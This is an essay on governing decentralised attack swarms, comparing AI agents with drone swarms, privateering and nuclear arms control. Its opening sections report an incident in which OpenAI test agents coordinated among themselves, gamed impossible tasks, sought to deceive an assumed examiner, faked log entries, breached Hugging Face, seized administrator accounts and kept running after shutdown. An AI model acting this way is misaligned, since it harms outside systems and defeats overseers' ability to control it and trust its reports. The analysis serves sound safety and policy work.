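OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit particular software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and it launched tens of thousands of them in separate environments. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

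On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for software packages. It left a message there asking for ideas. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages, and by 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

The agents shared the goal of getting a passing score on tasks they could not solve. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automatic examiner would read their logs and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about this examiner. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have simply submitted their answers.

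Some agents became coordinators, but none commanded the rest. The most active coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was running, and its share fell from about 20 to 5 per cent as others took over. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that coordinator.

Agents also copied conventions from each other. One set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another invented the same thing about five hours later because the main list had become too long, and by the next day the practice was spreading. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys.

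The attack grew in the way Robb describes. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and a second confirmed that it worked. That day, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as looking for information about the examiner, 25 as having an assignment or dividing up work with others, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they suggest that most agents joined because the attack looked useful rather than because another agent had told them to.

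Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. In one case the group dropped, on ethical grounds, a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. Like Anna, the agents that objected could refuse to take part but had no reliable way to restrain the others.

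The incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves without a plan, but weaker evidence about agents with thousands of different owners, because one company ran all the agents involved. About 95 per cent were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded improvised communication. METR thinks the agents' similarity may explain why they understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Agents built on different models and working for different people might have less in common.

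In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products made its agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems. But a volunteer who runs a downloaded model can leave such protections out.

### A shutdown that came too late

OpenAI ran all the agents and kept the research model to itself, so it had something close to an off switch. But it didn't know that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until the attack was over.

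Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test, but decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, heavy use by the agents crashed the package service. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day. The research model had gone through training while the earlier board was in use, so erasing the board had not removed the model's tendency to build one.

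Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity then fell sharply, but this is only weak evidence that removing leaders works, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time and the attack had also failed to produce the information the agents were looking for.

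Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI told it whose they were. By then another agent was coordinating some of the work, and the agents had returned to OpenAI's own package service, where they gained administrator privileges.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the test, disabled the parts of the package service that held the messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, and it had locked away their weights, the trained parameters that a model needs to run. Six days later it found another version still running.

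Even a complete shutdown would have left the agents' discoveries behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. A controller therefore has to stop the agents and also find what they left behind.

With the logs, METR could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it and read the reasoning behind it, which nobody could do with the IT Army. But nobody at OpenAI had connected the signs in time. The logs were also not fully reliable, since about 7 per cent of those METR examined contained actions that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the examiner.

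The logs were also far too long for three people to read, so METR used AI agents to search them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found mistakes in the agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI had limited the review to events up to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) also noted, so the account of the shutdown comes from OpenAI alone.

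### Who can cut off a model

A swarm whose members used AI agents would probably not run on one company's computers. How much anybody could do about it would depend on where the models run.

| Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | What a volunteer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's computers | The provider | Switch to another provider or an open-weight model |
| On rented computers, from downloaded weights | Each cloud company, for its own customers | Rent elsewhere and use the same copy |
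| On the volunteer's own computer | Nobody, short of seizing the computer | Continue, perhaps with a weaker model |
| On a fully peer-to-peer network | No single party | Continue while enough others contribute |

A company that hosts a model has more power over a swarm than a messaging platform does. Volunteers who lose a Telegram channel can still run their attack programs, but an agent can do nothing without its model. The provider may also notice thousands of accounts asking for help attacking the same bank, but to do so it has to monitor what its other customers are doing too.

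Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot close a user's account or repair copies already in circulation, and users can train the model further to weaken its refusals. The value of controlling hosted models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. If an open-weight model matches a hosted one after six months, banks and hospitals have six months to find and fix the weaknesses that such a model can exploit. After that, cutting off access to the hosted model does little to stop a determined attacker.

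Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that releasing a model does not give everyone its full capabilities. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and costs more than most people can afford. A government that cannot recall the weights can still ask data centre operators who is using their chips. Chips, like the fissile material in nuclear weapons, are hard to make and easier to control than knowledge.

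This argument is stronger against a single attacker than against a swarm. Suppose, with invented prices, that a server costs $20 an hour and can run 50 agents. One person who wants 5,000 agents must rent 100 servers for $48,000 a day. Few people can afford that, and a cloud company might well notice the order. But 5,000 volunteers could form groups of 50 and rent one server per group. Each volunteer would pay $9.60 a day, and no single order would look unusual.

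Kryś and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, which they call "compute structuring". Someone who wants to avoid rules for large training runs could split the work between several cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole run. To detect this, the companies would have to share information about their customers. A swarm's members would split up their computing without trying to avoid the rules, because each rents or owns a small part of it.

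Peer-to-peer networks could weaken control further, because their members' computers coordinate directly with each other and need no central server. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised training" to mean training a model on many contributors' computers with no central coordinator. They distinguish it from "distributed training", which one party coordinates, as when a large AI company trains a model across several data centres.

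Both methods became more practical because the computers now need to communicate less. In the usual approach, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data. The copies then combine their changes and continue training. Doing this constantly requires extremely fast connections between the chips. Newer methods often reduce the communication by a factor of about 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. When a model called INTELLECT-1 was trained across the internet, its copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

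By July 2025, start-ups had used such methods to train models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These models did worse on tests than other models of similar size, though the start-ups mainly wanted to show that the methods worked. No training system was yet fully decentralised. Either one server combined the changes, or one organisation assigned the work and monitored the machines, so a government had somebody to approach. Kryś and colleagues expected the largest companies to stay ahead because they could adopt any useful new method and afford better chips.

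A swarm that can download a model does not need to train one from scratch. It would therefore benefit sooner from peer-to-peer inference, in which many computers together run a finished model, than from shared training. Developers were already working on peer-to-peer inference in 2025. If they succeed, volunteers could pool their home computers to run a model too large for any one of them, and, as with Tornado Cash, a court would have no operator to summon.

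Such networks would also have legitimate uses. Kryś and colleagues point out that people could help train a model without handing over private data, and that collectively owned models could keep a few companies from gaining too much power. A ban would remove these benefits, and it might do little to stop a swarm that already has a good open-weight model.

### Limits instead of orders

Armed forces have a similar problem with drone swarms, even though they own every drone and write the software. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) examines how the American military has responded. Military planners want drones to react to each other and to their surroundings without waiting for a person, but small local changes can then have large and unpredictable effects on the whole swarm. Even in computer simulations, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how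 the drones start.

The planners' answer is "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal and leaves the details to the drones. Engineers shape the drones' behaviour in advance by adjusting the rules each one follows. A commander might, for instance, tell 100 drones to search a valley, stay west of the river and return within an hour, without choosing their routes. In one American research programme, drones were to recommend joint actions that a human supervisor could approve or reject.

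Hälterlein argues that drones may do something harmful that nobody intended if commanders interfere too little. Too much interference may take away the adaptability that made the drones useful, or even cause the behaviour commanders wanted to prevent. Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who helped to make swarming popular among military planners, still thought that somebody must keep an overall view and some central strategic control. Hälterlein relies on public documents and warns against taking the claims of armed forces and manufacturers at face value, so his article is better evidence of what planners want than of how well it works.

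The same approach might suit AI agents, since nobody could approve each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged. But limits would be harder to enforce in a swarm than in a military, which can test its drones, change their rules and ground them all if something goes wrong. Each volunteer in a swarm can choose different limits for their agents or remove them altogether.

### Markets for agents

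In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to govern agents with different owners. Their main concern is that many limited agents could together become as capable as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One collects news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None could produce the report alone, so testing them separately would not reveal what the group can do.

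Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents deal with each other in a controlled market with four layers of protection. First, the market's rules would reward good behaviour and separate the agents from the internet, banks and critical infrastructure. Second, each agent would have to meet safety standards. Third, monitors would watch how agents interact, and fourth, laws would apply to the whole system. Agents would obtain outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check agents' actions before those actions affected the real world.

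Several layers of defence are much safer than one if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers fails to stop one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if all four share a flaw that makes them miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

OpenAI's package service shows how such a shared flaw can arise. It was a gateway of the kind Tomašev and colleagues recommend, meant to give agents the software they needed without direct access to the internet. The agents used it to communicate with each other and to reach the internet, so one weak service undermined two protections.

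Market incentives may also work less well on agents than on people. Some of OpenAI's agents gave up what chance they had of passing the test to gather information for the others. A fine or a loss of reputation might not have deterred them, especially if they were about to stop running anyway, but it might deter their owners, who would still be there to pay. A market with such penalties would suit companies that want their agents to trade with other companies' agents. Someone who runs an open-weight model to attack a bank has no reason to join the market, and its rules would apply to that agent only if the bank and other services refused to deal with agents outside it.

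If they did refuse, whoever ran the market would have enormous power, because the operator would decide which agents may enter and could see much of what they exchange. A government or large company that gained control of the market could shut out competitors or dissidents, much as Robb fears a few platforms could do with speech. Agents might also try to take it over from within, as OpenAI's agents did when they made themselves administrators of the service meant to contain them.

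## The comparison with nuclear weapons control

Arguments about swarms and AI often borrow from nuclear weapons, but the comparison can support three separate claims:

- Swarms can coerce a state on such a scale that governments need a doctrine for them like the one they have for nuclear war.
- The system that controls nuclear weapons is a good model for governing swarms.
- Swarms are dangerous because they act between nuclear powers.

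None of these claims depends on the others. For example, a swarm that can only take down websites could still cause two nuclear powers to misjudge each other, and one that could black out a country would be a strategic threat even if no treaty could control it.

### Can a swarm coerce a state?

Strategists have compared digital attacks with nuclear war for decades. In 1976 Thomas Rona, a science adviser to the US Defense Department, suggested that information systems were becoming weapons themselves. For the next 20 years, American military thinkers mostly fitted his idea into existing theories of strategic bombing and nuclear war.

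Coercing a government means making it change its policy by hurting it or threatening to. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs a promise, because the victim has to believe that the harm will stop if it gives in. A nuclear-armed state can make both. No member of a swarm can make that promise for the others, so a swarm is better at punishing a government than at bargaining with one.

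Egypt's protesters forced Mubarak out in 2011, although the army had also abandoned him. Decentralised networks have a much weaker record in conflicts between states. Russia lost the business of hundreds of foreign companies in 2022 and came under attack from the volunteer hackers of the IT Army, but it went on fighting. The IT Army's worst confirmed effects were outages lasting days, whereas the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people.

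AI could narrow that gap. Snow warned in 2015 that new technologies, combined with open-source communities, could give individuals power to rival a state's. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and a breach of a government health data portal that Australia blamed on an OpenAI agent. These were serious break-ins, but neither came close to forcing a government to change its policy. The claim would become plausible if a swarm could keep a country's electricity off for weeks or spread a dangerous disease.

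Adopting a nuclear-style doctrine too early would also be dangerous. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation in extreme circumstances, which could include a major non-nuclear attack on civilians or infrastructure. That threat makes some sense against a government, but against volunteers in 40 countries it is either empty or a threat to kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

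### How nuclear control works

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The basic physics has been public for decades, but producing these materials takes reactors and reprocessing plants or large numbers of centrifuges, which are expensive and hard to hide.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Plant operators report what they hold, and inspectors check the reports with their own measurements, seals and cameras.

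Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 45 kg. It should have 95 kg left. If inspectors find 94 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for, which is well below a significant quantity. The method is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors then have to rely more on the seals and cameras.

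Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of them keep their weapons but requires them to pursue disarmament. The other members accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Few people within these states can order a launch. In the United States only the president can order one, and coded locks on many weapons prevent a crew or a thief from arming them without authorisation. Between states, the main restraint is deterrence. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, so a government that fires one can expect retaliation against its own country.

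Deterrence can still fail through a misunderstanding. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

### Arms control in late 2026

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, to 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

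The treaty had been losing force for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even so, both governments said they were keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Russia replied that the treaty should then also include Britain and France. China has refused to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. Fox News puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 4,000 each, probably because it excludes retired warheads.

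In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of any treaty framework extremely dangerous, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same vow about nuclear war 41 years earlier.

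The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections are still in place, so the system has not collapsed. But the Shenzhen meeting shows how much the system depends on governments' interests. Although the three men who could sign a treaty were in the same room, and their weapons are fairly easy to count, they did not agree to start negotiating.

### What a network offers instead

| What control needs | With nuclear weapons | With an open-source network |
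|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Fissile material, missiles and bombers | Accounts, servers and chips, but not copies of a program |
| Someone to sign | Nine governments, and those that might build a bomb | Sponsors and intermediaries, but nobody on behalf of the members |
| Someone to deter | The government that launched the attack | Sponsors, and the few members whom police can identify |
| Someone to order a stop | A national leader, before launch | Organisers, for machines that take targets from them |

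Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because nobody can copy it, so a theft of 8 kg leaves the plant 8 kg short. An inventory would show nothing missing after a thief copied an attack program or the weights of an AI model, because the original would still be there. Unlike nuclear weapons, attack programs can be sent over the internet and made without a huge investment, so they meet two of Snow's conditions for a technology that gives individuals great power.

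A nuclear treaty can succeed with relatively few signatures because most countries could not build a bomb quickly. A treaty on swarms would need nearly every country with an internet connection to sign, since volunteers can live anywhere and rent servers somewhere else. Each government would also be making promises on behalf of citizens it does not command.

The logic of deterrence fits in one line. A threat should keep people out of an attack if

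p × C > B,

where p is the chance that they will be punished, C is what the punishment would cost them, and B is what they gain by taking part. For a government considering a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, p is close to 1 and C may be the destruction of its country, so no ordinary gain is large enough.

Suppose a volunteer values taking part in a DDoS attack at €100, and a prosecution would cost her €20,000. The threat of prosecution deters her only if the chance of it is above 1 in 200. In Operation Eastwood, police arrested two of NoName057(16)'s estimated 4,000 supporters, or 1 in 2,000. On these numbers, police would need to make about ten times as many arrests for the threat to be credible. Volunteers may overestimate the risk, however, which is one reason to send them warnings.

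Governments can also reduce B. If a bank can absorb the flood of requests, each participant gains less, and nobody has to identify them. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and it works much better against a swarm than the threat of retaliation does.

Even nuclear weapons cannot always be stopped after launch. A president can recall bombers but not a ballistic missile in flight, so the locks and procedures all apply before launch. The IT Army's central target list worked somewhat like those locks, but anyone with a copy of the code could remove the restriction and share the altered version, whereas breaking the lock on a warhead gives someone the use of only that warhead.

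Nuclear control is therefore a poor model for a swarm as a whole, because all four parts depend on a small number of owners, which an open-source network does not have.

### The Baruch Plan

The system of nuclear control came about through failure and compromise. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempts to control atomic energy between 1944 and 1951. The most ambitious was the plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on behalf of the United States in June 1946.

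Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Countries could have run only the safer activities themselves. The authority would have had inspectors, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have used its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

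The Soviet Union wanted the reverse of the American plan, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons before any inspection. Each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk. If the Soviet Union accepted inspectors first, the United States would learn about Soviet industry while keeping a monopoly on the bomb. If the United States destroyed its weapons first, it would have to trust a closed country not to build any in secret. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

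Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support may be fragile and cynical. Some American officials sincerely wanted international control, while others valued the plan because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. Secrecy made the debate less informed, and policymakers mostly muddled through instead of following a grand strategy.

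The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years after Baruch's speech and was much less ambitious. It left the weapons with the states that already had them, and four more states have them today. That is still fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty may not fully explain this, since American promises to defend allies also gave some countries less reason to build a bomb.

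This history weakens the objection that a system for governing swarms is worthwhile only if it covers everybody. It also makes the nuclear model less attractive, because governments took more than two decades to negotiate even partial control, although each could sign agreements covering its own weapons.

### Treating chips like uranium

If AI agents become a swarm's most dangerous members, governments might have something physical to control after all. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should treat the most advanced AI chips much like fissile material. States have kept weapons of mass destruction from most terrorists by controlling scarce ingredients, and advanced chips are also scarce, hard to make and sold by few suppliers.

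Under their proposal, governments would license sales of these chips, record where each one is, and stop smuggling. Chips could also include features that confirm their location or disable them if they are moved somewhere unauthorised. AI companies would protect the weights of their most capable models from theft and train models to refuse dangerous requests. The proposal is aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. For rival states, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a form of deterrence in which each state could sabotage another's attempt to dominate through AI.

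Chips are easier to count than copies of a model, but the number a swarm would need for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as useful for a bomb in 2036 as it is now. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that requires 10,000 chips today would require about 160 of the same chips in four years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips they look for until even ordinary businesses had that many.

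People can also rent chips, so a government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. In November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a new AI capability at first requires enormous resources, but within a few years many more people can afford it. She argues that governments should use this interval, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. In that time, hospitals can repair their software and health agencies can improve their defences against new diseases.

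In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few companies. They add that societies might rely on nonproliferation and neglect other defences. They would rather make society resilient to attacks, whoever carries them out.

Hendrycks and his co-authors make the better case about the most capable new models, which only a few companies can train and many criminals would like to have. Controls on chips could also extend Toner's buffer, so the two approaches are compatible. But chip controls offer little protection from a swarm of people who each run an open-weight model on modest hardware, so banks and hospitals will need better defences against those people with or without the controls.

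### Taboos among strangers

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this is partly because leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country does not use. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint, she argues, because the United States also held back against enemies that could not retaliate in kind.

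A taboo may suit an open-source network better than any other part of nuclear control, because it can spread among strangers without an order or a treaty. A taboo against attacking targets that everybody recognises, such as hospitals, should be easiest to establish. It should be much harder to establish one that depends on whether a company has indirectly helped an army.

Taboos are less reliable in large groups, however. If each of nine governments has a 99.9 per cent chance of respecting one for a year, there is a 99.1 per cent chance that all nine will. If each of 10,000 volunteers is equally reliable, about ten will break it that year. This could be tolerable, because ten volunteers who attack a hospital usually do far less harm than one government that uses a nuclear weapon. The main danger is that thousands of others will copy them. A taboo that failed to prevent the attack could still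 prevent the copying if members condemned the attack instead of celebrating it.

Ordinary people may also respect such limits less than leaders do. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was developing a nuclear weapon. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. This suggests that a taboo would be weakest when breaking it seemed most effective. People answering a survey bear no responsibility for the result, so they may be more willing to choose a nuclear strike than they would be as president, but volunteers who join an attack from home may feel similarly detached.

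### Swarms between nuclear powers

Even a weak swarm can be dangerous if it confuses powerful governments. *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a study from the Dutch think tank HCSS, describes four ways a conventional war can become nuclear unintentionally. Defensive moves can look offensive, and military organisations can escalate by following their own routines. Commanders may lose the communications they need to follow events. Conventional and nuclear forces may also share bases or equipment, so an attack on one looks like an attack on the other.

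Volunteers could most easily worsen the last two problems. Suppose hackers disable a satellite link because they think ordinary troops are using it, but it also carries missile warnings. The government that owns it would see part of its warning system fail during a war and would not know whether a hostile state was preparing to strike.

In the first week of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, hackers claimed to have shut down the control centre of Russia's space agency. Dmitry Rogozin, who led the agency, denied it and warned that disabling any country's satellites would be a cause for war. The claim may well have been false, but volunteers had evidently chosen a target that a nuclear power considered extremely sensitive.

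This does not confirm Robb's account of the war, in which, as Crisis Investing put it, the odds of nuclear escalation were "far higher" than most people thought. Blank (2022) argues in *Russian Nuclear Strategy in the Ukraine War* that Russia's nuclear threats discouraged Western governments from helping Ukraine. If so, Russia had reason to make the threats to influence governments, regardless of what private companies and hackers did.

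The size of the danger is unknown, but a calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose swarms cause 20 serious incidents a year between nuclear powers, the victim wrongly blames the other government in 5 per cent of them, and 1 per cent of those mistakes lead to nuclear war. The annual risk of nuclear war is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 per cent, which would be intolerable. All three numbers are invented, and the last could be far too high. But halving any one of them halves the risk, so governments can make a swarm less dangerous without controlling its members, by making wrongful blame or escalation less likely.

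This claim has the strongest support of the three, although nobody has shown that a swarm has ever brought nuclear war closer. It applies mainly to attacks on military communications, warning systems and other targets that a government might connect with a coming strike, so it gives little reason to treat every boycott of a nuclear power as a nuclear risk.

### Why a hotline needs more than a denial

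Crisis channels carry over from nuclear control better than inspections do, because they don't require either side to control the attackers. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres to warn each other about cyber incidents. A government that learns its citizens are attacking a rival's power company can use such a link to tell the rival before it decides who is responsible.

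The hard part for an innocent government is convincing the victim that it had nothing to do with the attack, and practical help is better evidence of this than a denial. Suppose the victim thinks it equally likely that the other government ordered the attack or had nothing to do with it. Suppose also that an innocent government would hand over logs and close the attackers' servers nine times out of ten, and a guilty one two times out of ten. The probability that the other government is guilty then falls from 50 to about 18 per cent if it helps, and rises to about 89 per cent if it refuses.

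A channel is therefore most useful when the people at both ends already know each other and can arrange practical help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their armed forces have kept up some of this habit. They held a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and talks on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

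### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which name the channel differently. The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". The difference could matter if one side argued that it did not need to report an incident because only an ordinary AI system was involved.

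Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, suggested that they could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The second topic is closest to the problem of swarms. On 10 November he said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

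A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules that make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an agent that broke into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

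The attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government could not have warned Beijing during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. A lower threshold would have helped only if OpenAI had also reported the suspicious activity it noticed in June.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would not bind volunteers,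 but it might still give officials time to ask whether a swarm was responsible for an attack before a machine retaliated against a state.

The channel would also not have helped with the 2022 swarm, because the swarm targeted Russia and its members mostly used ordinary tools. Governments would have to extend the channel to other countries and to serious attacks by private groups, with or without AI. This would probably be easier to negotiate than limits on weapons, because each side would give up only some secrecy.

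### The end of privateering

Governments have also limited private violence by restraining its sponsors, as they did with privateering. The owner of a privateer deposited money to guarantee good behaviour and received a licence called a letter of marque. The crew could then capture enemy merchant ships but had to bring them before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful and whether the privateer's owner could sell the ship and cargo.

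In the Paris Declaration of 1856, Britain, France, Russia and four other powers agreed to abolish privateering, and dozens of states later joined them. The United States refused because it had a small navy and expected to need privateers in a war with a stronger one. It offered to sign if the others made nearly all private property at sea safe from capture, but they did not accept.

Privateering died out anyway. The Confederacy licensed privateers in the American Civil War, but Union ships blockaded its ports, and Britain and other neutral countries barred both sides from bringing captured ships into theirs. The privateers soon had almost nowhere to sell what they took. Neither Spain nor the United States used privateers in their war of 1898, although neither had joined the declaration.

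This suggests that an agreement among sponsors can work even if not everyone signs it, provided that private fighters depend on states. Privateers needed a licence to avoid being treated as pirates if caught, a court to make their captures legal, and a port where they could sell what they took. States could withhold all three without finding the privateers' ships.

A modern version could commit governments not to license, pay, equip or choose targets for civilians who attack other countries' civilian services. It would rule out the more aggressive kinds of cyber privateering that Snow suggested. It would also cover NoName057(16), if American prosecutors are right that a Russian state organisation created the group. Such a promise would be clearer than the law of state responsibility, because a victim would not have to prove that the sponsor controlled a particular attack.

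A ban on governments paying hackers would be much harder to verify than the 1856 declaration that abolished privateering. Privateers had to show their licences to prove that they were not pirates, so the state's involvement was public. A government that pays hackers usually wants to hide it, and the hackers have no reason to reveal it. Defectors, bank records and seized servers may expose some sponsors, but often years later.

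Governments may also give a banned practice a new name. In 1870, during its war with France, Prussia invited shipowners to offer their vessels for a "volunteer navy". The crews would wear naval uniforms and follow military discipline, and the owners would receive rewards for destroying French warships. France complained that this was privateering under another name, but Britain's legal advisers thought it was different enough to be lawful. The force never saw action. A similar dispute may arise over Ukraine's planned cyber reserve and its bonuses. Because a state is responsible for what its reservists do, an agreement should probably allow reserves and ban only unofficial sponsorship.

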